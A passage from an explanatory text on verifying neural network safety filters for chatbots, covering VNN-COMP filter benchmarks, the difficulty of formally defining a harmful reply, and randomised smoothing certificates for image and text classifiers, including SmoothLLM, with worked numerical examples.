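A developer could instead verify a small filter that screens messages before they reach the chatbot. VNN-COMP includes two such filters, both sentence classifiers with 4,000 parameters. One recognises users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. For each problem, the benchmark's designers take a sentence, generate rewordings, convert them all into embeddings of 30 numbers each, and find the smallest box that contains these points. The verifier then tries to prove that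 the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the much larger network that produces the embeddings.

### Defining a harmful reply

All these proofs concern properties that someone could write down exactly. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses an animal classifier to show how hard that can be. To prove that it recognises dogs, a verifier would need a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to define because it only compares the network's outputs with each other.

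Defining "harmful reply" raises the same problem. Advice to stop taking a medicine may be dangerous for one patient and correct for another who is having an allergic reaction. Whether it is harmful depends on the patient's condition, the drug and what the patient is likely to do next, and nobody has a formula that covers all of this. A list of forbidden terms, like those Nazeri and colleagues used, is precise, but a reply can encourage someone to stop treatment without using any listed term.

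The developer could use the grading model as the definition and try to prove that the grader's score stays below 0.8 for every message. This is a formal property because the grader is a network with fixed weights. But the verifier would have to handle two language models and every reply that could pass between them, and a reply that the grader mistakenly scored below 0.8 would still satisfy the property.

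Comparing replies may be more practical. The developer could choose one request that the chatbot should clearly refuse and try to prove that it also refuses every version with up to three changed words. The developer would have to define refusal, which is simpler than defining harm, but may not have thought of every request that deserves a refusal.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify the area around an input without access to the weights. It does this by replacing the classifier with a new system that makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common answer.

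Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for this method in 2019. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and the classifier gives the winning answer with probability at least $p > 1/2$. Then the winning answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The formula works for any classifier, however erratic, because two inputs that are close together produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies. The vote shares must then be similar too. The tester no longer has to assume smoothness, because the averaging creates it.

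The tester estimates $p$ from a sample, using the same calculation as for a failure rate. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified distance is about 1.23. Testing 100,000 noisy copies that all get the same answer would only raise it to about 1.9.

A tester can't add a small amount of normal noise to a word, so versions for text swap words for synonyms, delete them or hide them. Zeng and colleagues developed a version that hides words in 2021. Suppose a message has $n$ words and each copy shows only $k$ of them, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces $d$ words, a copy is unaffected whenever all the replaced words are hidden. The attacker can therefore change the vote share by at most

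$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two possible answers, the attack cannot change the result if $p - \Delta > 1/2$. For a 50-word message with five words showing in each copy and $p = 0.993$, this holds for up to six replaced words, whatever the replacements are. But the classifier has to reach its answer from a tenth of the message. If each copy shows half the words, the method cannot certify even one replacement.

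Many of the possible six-word replacements are changes that an embedding-based kernel would treat as large, but a complete rewording usually changes far more than six words. The method also needs a fixed set of answers to vote on, such as "harmful" and "harmless", so it suits a filter better than a chatbot that writes free text. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to chatbots by randomly changing characters in several copies of a message and voting on whether the replies show a successful attack. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed, which the tester has no general way to verify.

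The certificate applies only to the smoothed system, so the developer has to deploy the vote, with many runs for every user message. Certifying all 100,000 messages in the pool with 1,000 copies each would take 100 million runs. At 99.9% confidence for each message, up to 100 of the certificates could be wrong on average. Roughly doubling the number of copies would reduce the chance of any wrong certificate to 5% while keeping the certified distances the same.
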